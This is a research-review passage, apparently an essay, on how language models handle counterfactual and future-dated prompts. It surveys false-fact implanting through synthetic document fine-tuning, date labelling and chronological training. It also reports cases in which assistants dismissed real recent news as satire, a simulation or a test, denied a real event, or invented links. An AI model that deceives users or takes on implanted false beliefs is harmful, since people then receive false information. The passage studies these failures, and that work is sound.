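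A score of about half doesn't settle the argument for either side. Wentworth's claim that a prompt alone can never get a model to answer a counterfactual query is too strong for scenarios of 38 words, and newer models may well do better. But a competent person today could write every correct answer in the benchmark, because the consequences an author would imagine and the real ones are the same when the story is this short. They would differ if the story covered decades of research, because an author can't describe a discovery convincingly in detail without more or less making it. Even a model that could make the discovery might leave it out if it was predicting what an author who couldn't make it would write.

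### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Wentworth himself suggested modifying the model's internals. He cited recent work that had got decent answers to counterfactual queries this way, but doubted that the method was robust or could yet handle anything as complicated as a world in which researchers solve alignment.

He also saw a difficulty that better tools wouldn't remove. Suppose a model gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and somebody edits it so that no takeover happens. The model must still fill in how the world avoided one. At odds like these the likeliest explanations are bizarre, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid, and hardly any of them leave researchers working in peace. The editor would have to specify the dull, pleasant version in detail. (One could reply that the model in this example is conditioning again, since it looks for a cause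 of the edited fact. But "no takeover" isn't a single event that anyone can switch off, so some choice of mechanism seems unavoidable.)

Later work supports the worry about robustness. Ravfogel and colleagues devised a way to see what an edit changes. Each token a model generates depends on the scores it computes and on random noise. They inferred noise that could have produced a given text, then reused it to generate text with the edited model, so that any difference came from the edit. In models such as GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, narrow edits had wider effects. For instance, some edits that targeted gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

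*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making a model accept a false fact. It tested whether Llama 3.3 70B used the fact in related tasks, whether the model defended it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activations resembled those for true statements.

Prompting did fairly well on the first test. Models with a persuasive prompt used the false fact when writing code or making estimates, but they often abandoned it when a second model argued with them. Direct editing of the network, which is closest to what Wentworth had in mind, did poorly throughout. The best method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the fact for granted. A model trained this way on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F kept to it through long arguments.

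The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, yet it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from truths using the model's activations, and the classifier relied partly on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios. This hints that the model partly treated the new "facts" as suppositions, which would be a mild form of reading them as fiction, although the researchers caution that a difference in activations needn't mean disbelief.

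Their documents started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, because a bare fact leaves too much open, such as whether a change in gravity also changes the length of the year. Wentworth demands detail for the same reason. Ideally, a model would revise everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else. According to *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters revised related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones, while one with 8 billion mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always revise the related ones.

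Fine-tuning a new model for every false fact is laborious. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that believes any fact its prompt states. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, using up to 10,000 facts and placing the relevant one in a special tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts left out of training and measured how often it acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

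If this holds up in larger models, Wentworth's division between prompting and changing internals becomes less sharp, since one round of training would let a prompt do much of what an edit does. But the method was weakest on facts dated after the training cutoff, where users of future-dated prompts need it most, and there it fell short of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning in every evaluation. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model's training data doesn't cover these events, so the model attributes them to the prompt. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' model declined 50% of questions on such events before fine-tuning and still declined about 20% afterward because the events came after its cutoff.

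Wentworth's reply about fiction applies to these experiments too. Present-day language models wrote all of the synthetic documents, which describe an imagined world where the fact is true. Training on them can teach a model to take an imagined world seriously, which is most of what the commenter wanted. The training adds no knowledge of what people in such a world would find out, so the model would still have to work that out.

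## The view that models must be trained on correctly dated text

A third view is that developers should train models with reliable information about when each text appeared, so that users can set a date without having to convince the model of it. Typing "March 2050" at the top of an ordinary prompt gives the model little evidence of the date, because anyone can type one. Hubinger and colleagues think it "quite likely" that training can make models generalise to the future, even if they don't do so by default.

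### Labels for date and source

A story set in 2034 may have been published in 1985, and a model trained on ordinary text has to infer from the style that 2034 is part of the plot. Developers could instead attach *metadata* to every text, labels that state its publication date and source. This story's label would read 1985, so the model could learn to distinguish the year in a plot from the year on a label. Someone who wants a textbook on fusion power from 2040 would then put 2040 and the name of an academic publisher on the label, and nothing in training would have linked such a label to fiction.

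The idea isn't new. An early language model called CTRL learned from texts with metadata in front of them, and *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to dates. The paper addresses facts that expire, such as the name of the president, which a model gets wrong if it learned from text collected at one moment. Labels may not add much, since plenty of text already contains its date, often in the web address of a news article, and a large model can learn from that. Labels would mostly make the information consistent.

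They would also let a user get a forecast from the model without generating any text. Take the headline "France enters war" with a label that names the New York Times. The user looks up the probability the model gives these words when the label is dated 2030, and again when it is dated 2040. If the newspaper would print the headline only in the event of a war, then:

P(headline | date) = P(war | date) × P(headline | war, date)

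The last factor is tiny because a war can produce thousands of different headlines. But if this factor is the same for both dates, it cancels when the user divides one result by the other. Suppose the model gives the headline a probability of 2 in a billion in 2030 and 6 in a billion in 2040. The model's implied probability of war is then three times as high in 2040.

This works only if the model treats the label as accurate and the newspaper as a report of real events. Novels set in 2040 probably contain more wars than newspapers do, so a model that had started to treat the later label as a sign of fiction could show the same threefold rise.

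### Why a few false labels would do so much harm

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a design they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Each block of metadata gives the web address and the date, in random order, between a special opening marker and a closing one. The blocks appear at random points in the training text, not always at the top.

Because the labels are placed randomly, a user can interrupt any text, insert the opening marker, and see which date and address the model predicts. The labels can therefore be used to check a prompt as well as to write one. If a user supplies three paragraphs of a supposed report from 2050 and the model's most likely address is a website for short stories, the user can tell before reading the continuation that the prompt has failed.

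The design requires developers to commit to making every label in training as genuine as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model, so that it never predicts a deliberately false label.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the condition has to be so strict. Suppose a developer labels a billion texts and gets one label in a million wrong, which leaves 1,000 false labels. Perhaps 20 of them carry a date after the training cutoff, because the software mistook the year in which a novel is set for the year it was published. The labels as a whole are 99.9999% accurate, but every label dated after the cutoff is false, since the developer had stopped collecting text by then. The model's only examples of texts with future dates are therefore 20 novels, so a user who writes 2050 on a label can expect the model to produce another novel.

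Without those 20 errors, the model would have no examples and would have to extrapolate from how text changes between earlier labels. It might do this badly, but it wouldn't be trained toward the wrong answer.

The user's label is also false, because nobody prompting a model today has a page from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues think this should be fine as long as false labels never appear in training. Ideally, the model predicts only what the process that collected its training data would produce, and in that process labels are always true. But a model might instead learn to predict any stream of data that resembles what it has seen, including prompts, and then a false label in a prompt could be a problem. They also grant that a label is only one more observation, which somebody could have faked. They hope further evidence in the prompt would outweigh this doubt, so their approach still relies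 partly on the first view of the problem.

Accurate dates for a billion web pages are hard to get in practice. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted their training text by the date a crawler saved each page, and they note that a page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. This didn't matter for their purpose, which was to keep later text out. A label with the crawl date would also correctly state when a page was saved, but a user who set it to 2050 would be asking for any page still online in 2050, including one written in 1998.

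### Training in order of time

Developers usually mix texts from all dates, so a model may be trained on an election's result before the first report of the campaign. Hubinger and colleagues' other main suggestion is to train on texts in date order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has already been trained on. Predicting a page from next month would then be the same task the model had done throughout training. The model would also have good reason to treat the page as real, because each time it was given text from after the latest date it had reached, that text was real.

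They raise an objection to this themselves. Thirty years of text in daily order give a model nearly 11,000 forecasts to practice on, but each looks only one day ahead. If the developer divides the same text into ten-year blocks, the jumps are long enough to be interesting, but there are only two of them, so the model gets hardly any practice at long forecasts.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that a model that robustly predicts the next minute can probably be run repeatedly to predict much further ahead. How well this works depends on how errors build up. Going from 2026 to 2050 one year at a time takes 24 steps. If each step preserved 95% of the text's faithfulness as a forecast, about 29% would remain. After the first step, the model would also be working from text it had written itself. Elsewhere in the same paper, they worry that a model that recognises its own output could write anything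 and still be predicting correctly, because it is predicting what it will write itself.

A small trial with research abstracts is encouraging. Researchers used abstracts from previous years to model those of future papers in natural language processing. Word frequencies in this field follow trends ("neural" became much more common after 2013 and "pretrain" after 2018), and an influential abstract can indicate what many later ones will be about. These models did better, in automatic and manual evaluations, than models that ignored time and learned from the most recent text. Abstracts in one field are an easy case, though, and writing the papers would be much harder than forecasting which topics will be popular.

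### The present that a model absorbs from its text

Separate evidence indicates that a model picks up its sense of the present from its training text and that this is hard to change later. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and varied the year. They took the first year for which a model was more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will" than with "was" or "were" as the model's implicit current year. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of only 0.85 years.

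Two of these models, from the OLMo2 family, were pre-trained in two stages, and the researchers could compare them with the text of each stage. The second stage's text implied a later year than the first's, and the year implied by the models also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in one and from 2022 to 2024 in the other. This fits the idea that the dates in the training text determine which year a model treats as the present. But the second stage's text was also a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, so the comparison isn't a test of time-ordered training.

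The researchers then tried to move the current year in finished models.

| Method | Year the model states when asked | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a year in the prompt | Matched the target in 94.6% of cases | Matched in 1.7% of cases |
| Fine-tuning on text with shifted years | Moved easily | Matched in one of eight models |
| Editing the weights to change tense | Hardly moved | Came within six years of the target |

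Stating the date in a prompt may not be enough. A model might accept that the year is 2050 but still write about 2035 in the future tense. Someone today pretending to write from 2050 is more likely to make that mistake than a real author in 2050, so the mistake becomes evidence that the text is fiction. Fine-tuning on shifted dates worked only when the target year was close to the one the base model already implied. This result favours dating text correctly during pre-training, although nobody has shown that pre-training with date labels would make a model's tenses match the label.

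### Inferring the date from the text and the text from the date

The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* starts from a complaint about chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030 can't tell whether the answer is a real extrapolation, a set of science-fiction tropes, or text that training has optimised to sound helpful. The essay proposes labels, as Hubinger and colleagues do, and adds a further demand. Developers would train the model to infer the date from a text, then swap the two halves of each example and train it to produce a text from the date. The two skills should fit together in the way that Bayes' rule requires:

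P(text | date) = P(date | text) × P(text) / P(date)

Training can estimate both sides and penalise the model for any difference between them.

The penalty is useful because a model may know more about dates than its writing shows. Suppose GPT-4o could have recognised that its imitations of early twentieth-century prose read as modern. A penalty on the disagreement would then train it to use that knowledge when writing.

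The essay describes agreement between two directions of inference, from date to text and from text to date, as a kind of honesty. A commenter objected that a model given the date January 10, 2026 and asked for the day of the week and the phase of the moon should answer "Saturday, Last Quarter". Nobody could work out the date from this answer, and the commenter saw nothing dishonest in that.

Bayes' rule doesn't require the model to recover the exact date, so the objection doesn't apply. Saturdays come every 7 days and last-quarter moons about every 29.5 days, so the two coincide on roughly one day in 206, or about 53 days in thirty years. A model that starts with all dates in that period equally likely should give each of the 53 a probability of about 2%, and the two directions agree if it does. They would disagree if the model gave all its probability to January 10, 2026, or gave any to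 a Tuesday.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can be consistent and wrong. A model might write science fiction whenever the date label is 2030, and also guess 2030 whenever it sees such a story without a label. Because the two habits agree, the model incurs no penalty for inconsistency. Training on correct labels would discourage the wrong guesses, since the stories would be labeled with their publication years, but no training text shows what 2030 is really like. According to the essay, a model trained this way could still draw on science fiction, and would only be more likely to produce what the user asks for.

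A request for news from 2030 also involves two labels, one for the date and one for the type of text. The effect of each label alone doesn't determine their combined effect, so the model needs training on combinations. It must also not infer anything from which labels are present. If most of the texts that name an author are academic papers, naming an author could make the model write like an academic, whoever the author is.

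*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes a model, TLM-1, that learned both directions, though without the penalty. TLM-1 fills in gaps in a text instead of continuing it. It was trained on about 750 million words of American English published between 1990 and 2019. Each text was preceded by a label for its year, which was hidden 90% of the time during training so that the model had to predict it. By the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct year for 70% of texts.

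TLM-1 made much less use of the dates when writing. Given the sentence "President [blank] made a speech today", it filled the gap with "Obama" whichever year was on the label. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that an imbalance in the training text, or the influence of the undated model they started from, caused this. They got better answers by putting each candidate name in the gap, hiding the label, and measuring how strongly the completed sentence pointed to the year in question. This method recovered each president's term.

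The invented numbers below show how the two methods can differ when the year is 1995.

| | Clinton | Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Model's starting probability for the name | 0.5% | 99% |
| Probability of 1995, given a sentence with the name | 10% | 0.1% |
| Odds with the model's starting probabilities | 1 | 2 |
| Odds with equal starting probabilities | 100 | 1 |

The model's ability to date text strongly favours Clinton, but its initial bias towards Obama is stronger. Duderstadt and Helm discarded that bias and gave the four most likely names equal starting probabilities. This approach is appealing for generating text from the future, because the obstacle is that such text starts with a low probability. But someone still has to supply the candidates, which is easy for presidents' names and hard for the text of an unwritten paper.

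TLM-1 also has no label for any year after 2019, so nobody can ask it about 2050 directly. Its internal representations of the 30 years lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, although nothing in its training specified the order of the years. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that extending the curve would give a label for a later year, which could be used to forecast later language, but they haven't tried it. They also point out an obstacle to building the same thing as an ordinary left-to-right language model. If the label comes before the text, the model can't use the text to infer it, and if it comes later, the model generates the words before it without the date. Scattering labels at random points, as in the design described by Hubinger and colleagues, would give the model some practice at both inferring dates from text and predicting text from dates.

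### Models with a fixed cutoff

Researchers can train a model on text from before some past year and compare its expectations with what people later wrote, a check they can't make on a forecast of 2050. Several groups have built such models, mostly to keep hindsight out of financial research. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released a family of chat models, each with its own cutoff date. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that greater scale closes much of the quality gap between such models and unrestricted ones.

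Yan and colleagues trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and measured their *perplexity* on company news headlines from each quarter. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The relative perplexity of the model with the 2020 cutoff stopped falling at about the cutoff and rose steadily afterwards. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs.

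Higher perplexity doesn't imply that a model treats a headline as fiction. A headline from 2023 contains new companies and events, which would be hard to predict even for a model that treated the headline as genuine. Another experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that a one-year gap reduces performance only slightly. Each model judged whether headlines from the year after its cutoff were good or bad news for a share price, and trading on these judgements would have earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. The 2024 model, whose training text covered the period, reached 3.65. But the prompt contained no date, so the models had little reason to treat the headlines as fiction. Yan and colleagues didn't examine how their models continue a page dated after their cutoff.

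Talkie has the longest gap. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained this 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026), then measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to it. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

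The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and predicts that a second world war is unlikely. This description resembles 1930 with the date changed, which makes it much closer to a counterfactual present than to a forecast. Wentworth would predict this result, since the model returned what people of its own time might have imagined. However, a single model's answers don't prove much, and talkie only shows what happens without the remedies in this section.

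### Writing the altered world into the training data

Date labels and chronological ordering are meant for future-dated prompts and do little for counterfactual ones, which may carry an ordinary date and still conflict with what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues mention the more drastic option of removing from the training data whatever makes the user's scenario implausible. The model would then not start by assigning the scenario a very low probability, because it would never have seen the evidence against it. They warn that the model might learn to predict the filtering process instead.

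It would often be hard to know what to remove, because much of the evidence that something didn't happen is that later text doesn't mention it. If researchers had announced a solution to AI alignment in 2015, nearly everything written about AI since would mention it, so the filter would have to remove ten years of articles that don't. A fixed cutoff is a crude version of this filter, since a model whose training text stops in 2014 has seen nothing that contradicts the announcement.

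The alternative is to add text about the altered world. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this with invented events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. They had language models generate the events and then checked them by hand, making sure for example that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters struck the same place at once. About 35% of the entities needed manual edits, which suggests that the futures models invent unaided are not very consistent.

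Supplying the invented facts in the prompt worked poorly. When methods that look up relevant facts added them to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.09% of questions correctly, largely because it declined to answer 72.53% of the time, even when the prompt contained the facts. Zheng and colleagues then trained models, first on synthetic news articles of about a thousand words that reported the events, and then on pairs of answers that taught the model to prefer a correct answer to an outdated one, a hallucination or a needless refusal. This improved accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods, and accuracy was highest when the trained models also received ten relevant facts in the prompt. Training and added evidence therefore seem to complement each other, at least for answering questions.

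The same paper helps explain which implanted facts hold. Older tests of this kind alter entrenched facts, for instance by moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which conflicts with many other facts, such as the country's place in European football. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on such altered facts, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Their invented future events conflict with few other facts. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar difference between the false baking temperature and the false law of gravity.

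Slocum and colleagues' model still declined some questions about events after its cutoff, even after training on documents about them, and although nothing in its earlier training data contradicted them. Models probably reject altered facts because of what they say, and future facts because of when the events are supposed to have happened. Zheng and colleagues worked directly on the resistance to future facts by making refusals a losing answer in training.

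Their method also conflicts with the rule that no label in training may be false. An invented news report dated 2032 has a false label, and training on thousands of such reports repeatedly pairs future dates with synthetic text. This does no harm if the goal is to teach a model who won an imaginary World Cup. But it could be worse than the 20 mislabelled novels for someone who later wants the model to estimate what people will actually write in 2032, because the model would have learned to imitate another language model's idea of that year.

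## Do models judge future-dated text to be false or invented?

The three views differ on the remedy, but all assume that models mishandle text from after their training cutoff. Much of the evidence on how often this happens is hard to interpret because it mixes up several behaviours.

Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024 and a user asks about an election in 2026. If the model doesn't know who won, it may say so or decline to answer. It may deny that the election happened. Or it may treat the user's account as fiction or a test and play along. Only this last response counts as reading the text as fiction. A model that doesn't know about an event can still treat a news report about it as factual and continue it.

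Developers often want a model to admit ignorance. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates training cutoffs by asking models about dated events. Grok-4 answered well about events from early 2021 to late 2024, and its refusals were consistent with training to decline questions about later events. When asked directly, it gave its cutoff as November 2023, about a year too early. A model can therefore be wrong about its own cutoff, but a refusal like this doesn't indicate that it would disbelieve a news report.

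### The authenticity test of 2023

The earliest evidence comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, an early fine-tuned OpenAI model, and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, including some it had accepted with an earlier date. Some of these articles had no obvious clue to the year, such as a mention of a particular event, so the date itself seems to have changed the answer.

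However, the results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Comparing the dates with the contents would have exposed both errors, so the model probably did not reject articles from 2050 by reasoning carefully about the future.

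Hubinger and colleagues give no counts, which makes the result hard to weigh. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model answered at random when tested on 100 articles, each dated once to 2015 and once to 2050. About 25 articles would pass only with the 2015 date, which looks like disbelief in the future, but about 25 others would pass only with the 2050 date. An experimenter who noticed only the first group would have many examples of an effect that didn't exist. The word "often" suggests that the real results were more lopsided, but confirming that would require both counts.

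There is also a problem with the question. In January 2023, a newspaper article dated 2050 had to be a fake, so "inauthentic" was the right answer. That answer is also vague, since it covers forgeries, satire and misprints as well as fiction. The test shows at most that a model noticed something wrong with the date, which is still a problem for anyone who wants the model to accept a page as a document from 2050.

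Hubinger and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the real present, even when they told it not to. For instance, it used "today" to mean the time of writing rather than the future date in the prompt. A present-day author imagining the future would be expected to do the same, but the habit may have another cause. When van Adrichem and colleagues told a small model that the year was 1988, its verb tenses still implied that the present was 2022. They tried 351 years between 1900 and 2250, and the implied present always fell between 2019 and 2030. Real documents from 1988 are common, so that date should not have made the prompt look like fiction. The model seems to have been unable to move its present in either direction, and the same limitation may explain GPT-3.5's misplaced "today".

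The same investigation led Hubinger and colleagues to withdraw their future-dated example, which is a reason to be cautious about single samples, including those in the authenticity test.

They "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and call for more study. Their best guess is that models of the time mostly imagined a counterfactual present, but they think direct evidence would be hard to get without better tools for examining a model's internals. The models they tested are now several generations old.

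### Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about real news

By 2026, many assistants could search the web, so people could see how a model handled real documents from after its training cutoff. Such cases remove the main ambiguity in the 2023 test, because a model that calls a real news report invented is wrong.

The blogger jefftk (2026) describes such errors by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. In February he asked it ordinary questions about current affairs and read the displayed summaries of its reasoning.

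| Subject of the question | How the reasoning described the search results or the request |
|---|---|
| Who leads the US Department of War | "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are the most advanced | Hypothetical, because they named models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 |
| The vice president hosting a talk show from the White House | "almost certainly simulated", and probably a test |
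| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | Possibly a request for predictions, a fictional setting, a wrong clock or a testing mode |

Gemini nevertheless correctly named the head of the Department of War. For the talk show, it planned to treat the search results as "current reality" and to add a disclaimer only if necessary. According to jefftk, it nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, but first spends a lot of time and computation constructing a hypothetical scenario.

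Missing information can't explain these cases, because the answers were in the search results. Gemini also didn't deny the events to the user. Its reasoning comes closer to treating the text as fiction than anything in the 2023 paper, since it explicitly classified the document as satire or a simulation. But that classification stayed mostly in the reasoning. The question about surprising events is a partial exception, because Gemini planned to answer it with a "future forecast" framed as current news.

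The search results looked invented partly because they contained unfamiliar names. Neither a product released after a model's cutoff nor a made-up product appears in its training text. In a test used by Sutradhar and Roger, a model completes the sentence "Is … real or fictional? It is" for various names. Their original model, Qwen3-8B, could tell real entities from made-up ones it had never seen, such as a substance called orrenite. If it did so partly by recognising the real names, it would probably misjudge a real product launched after its cutoff, though the published test doesn't include any such products.

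The problem is older than Gemini 3. In March 2025, a user sent Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called it "hypothetical", according to the user's post on Google's developer forum, *Time craziness from the past*. That November, Gemini 3 accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it about the date, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

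Two other complaints on the forum describe a different mistake, in which the model accepted a file as a genuine record and rejected only its date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model's reasoning attributed some dates in 2025 to a wrongly set clock on the user's computer. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user called raoul showed a model a log with an entry from 2026, which the model took for a bug. This mistake is closer to imagining a counterfactual present than to reading the file as fiction.

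These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs. People post about a model's reasoning when it is strange, and jefftk chose his questions after he had noticed the problem. Google DeepMind measured what it calls *date confusion* more systematically, using 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The problem may not be specific to Google's models. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick comparison and found that two of the company's open-weight Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

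*Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, a report on OpenAI's user forum, describes ChatGPT giving an up-to-date briefing on the football tournament and then retracting it when the user asked "Is this a simulation?" The report suggests that a setting with the word "simulation" in its name, which appeared in the documentation of ChatGPT's search tool, may have caused the retraction. If so, the model had some basis for its mistake. The question was also leading, so this case is weak evidence of how models judge recent news when nobody suggests that it is fake.

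### ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes some of the answers. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. The search service Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that any such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

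ChatGPT clearly denied the story, but its answer doesn't show a model reading a document as fiction. It apparently hadn't looked at any news reports and had only the user's question, whereas Gemini had reports to read and doubted them. Perplexity's mention of hypothetical scenarios is the closest either answer came to calling the story invented.

Wired called the errors "expected behavior" and attributed them to training cutoffs. Its version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), arguing that if the cutoff were the real limit, the answers would always be out of date. But when the Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center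 blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches cost money and take time, and chatbots rely on automated systems to decide which questions need one. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

Readers' comments on Slashdot support this account. Several readers got correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot within hours of Wired's test. A complaint about Google's products, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, also supports the account. In it, a user describes how Gemini, working inside a coding tool, offered to add references to a website and invented links that led nowhere. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several working, current links.

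The Tow Center's argument shows that an old training cutoff isn't enough to produce a denial, but ChatGPT probably wouldn't have made this mistake with a more recent one. Much more coverage was also available on January 5 than on the morning of the raid, so the decision to search may not have been the only thing that changed.

A failure to search doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture instead of saying that it had no information about it. A Slashdot commenter made this point, adding that nobody would have complained about a chatbot that said it had no information on recent events. The most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it on this case, is that the model treated the end of its training text as the present. The absence of any report of Maduro's capture would be excellent evidence against it if it were still September 2024, but is no evidence either way in January 2026.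 On this account, the denial was a sensible inference from a wrong date, and the model need not have treated the user's question as fiction.

Some denials lasted much longer. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April blog post from In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument in which ChatGPT still denied that Maduro had been captured. ChatGPT accepted the capture about a month later. The web was full of reports of it by April, so a shortage of news can't explain the denial, but this is only one user's experience.

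### Accuracy on later claims

If models generally took recent news to be false, fact-checking tests might show it, but the published results conflict. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from after its training data ended. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model's accuracy rose from 72.57% on claims from before its cutoff to 80.45% on later ones. The older GPT-3.5 improved even more, from 66.05% to 79.75%.

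Neither pair of figures shows whether GPT-4o disbelieved later claims, because the effect of disbelief on overall accuracy depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose a model judges 70% of older claims correctly and calls every later claim false. Its accuracy rises to 80% if 80% of the later claims are false, but falls to 50% if only half are. These invented figures are close to GPT-4o's real ones, but that doesn't show that GPT-4o behaved this way. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* offers a more mundane explanation for its own result, which is that a claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it. Measuring disbelief would require the accuracy on true claims alone.

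Models also make the opposite mistake of failing to reject false claims. *LiveFact* (2026) tests whether models can classify recent claims as real, fake or ambiguous when given evidence. Its examples of errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 include false claims that the model called ambiguous despite having enough evidence to reject them. A model with a strong tendency to deny recent events should have rejected these easily. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake material circulating online, several repeated misinformation, in some cases by accepting fabricated images as real. Models evidently don't treat everything new as false. Gemini's suspicion of real search results seems to be a narrower fault, which can occur alongside a tendency to accept actual fakes.

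Most of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* found that chatbots could still be out of date even when they can search the web, but this finding is about missing knowledge rather than disbelief. No published reports seem to address whether the models released in autumn 2026 still disbelieve the date.

### Judging a text and continuing it

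All of these observations come from assistants that gave a verdict or answered a question. Someone who prompts a base model with a page from 2050 wants the model to continue the page, not judge whether it is authentic, and a model's verdict can be a poor guide to what it would write.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the years models stated with the verb tenses they used, and found that the two can differ widely. When told the year, Qwen3.5-9B stated it correctly every time, but its tenses matched it for only 1.1% of the years tried. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also stated every year correctly, and its tenses matched 53.3% of them. Gemini 3 Pro shows the opposite mismatch, calling the news a simulation in its reasoning but reporting it as fact in its answer.

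A model may also go along with a claim while its internal activity represents the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of this in the unmodified Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none.

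The unmodified model was reading text written by a version trained to accept such facts, but a check that used only the prompt gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the facts were false, so the model was right to register them as such. The paper doesn't include the same count for a true report of an event after the cutoff, which is the measurement that would bear on Gemini's mistake.

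The evidence from 2026 shows that an assistant can mistake genuine text from after its cutoff for satire or a simulation. Nobody in these reports gave a base model a future-dated page and examined the continuation, so they don't establish that a base model would continue one as a story. The evidence does weaken Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a model may accept text from beyond its cutoff because it can't be sure when its training data stopped. Gemini 3's training text ran through 2024, and its reasoning still treated real reports from early 2026 as part of an alternate reality.

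## Is the disbelief learned in pre-training or in later fine-tuning?

If models doubt dates after their training cutoff because their training data contains no genuine records from that period, every good predictor should doubt them too, and anyone who prompts a base model will have to deal with this. But the assistants that expressed such doubts had also been fine-tuned. If some of the example answers in fine-tuning showed an assistant questioning the date, a model may have learned to do the same. In that case, Gemini's remarks about simulated news are weak evidence about predictors in general, and developers could remove the habit by changing the example answers.

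Both explanations could be partly right. Pre-training might lead a model to treat dates after its training cutoff as imaginary, and fine-tuning might determine whether it says so. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep the base model the same and vary the fine-tuning.

### Which stage of fine-tuning matters

Fine-tuning usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to predict example answers, much as it learned to predict web pages in pre-training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

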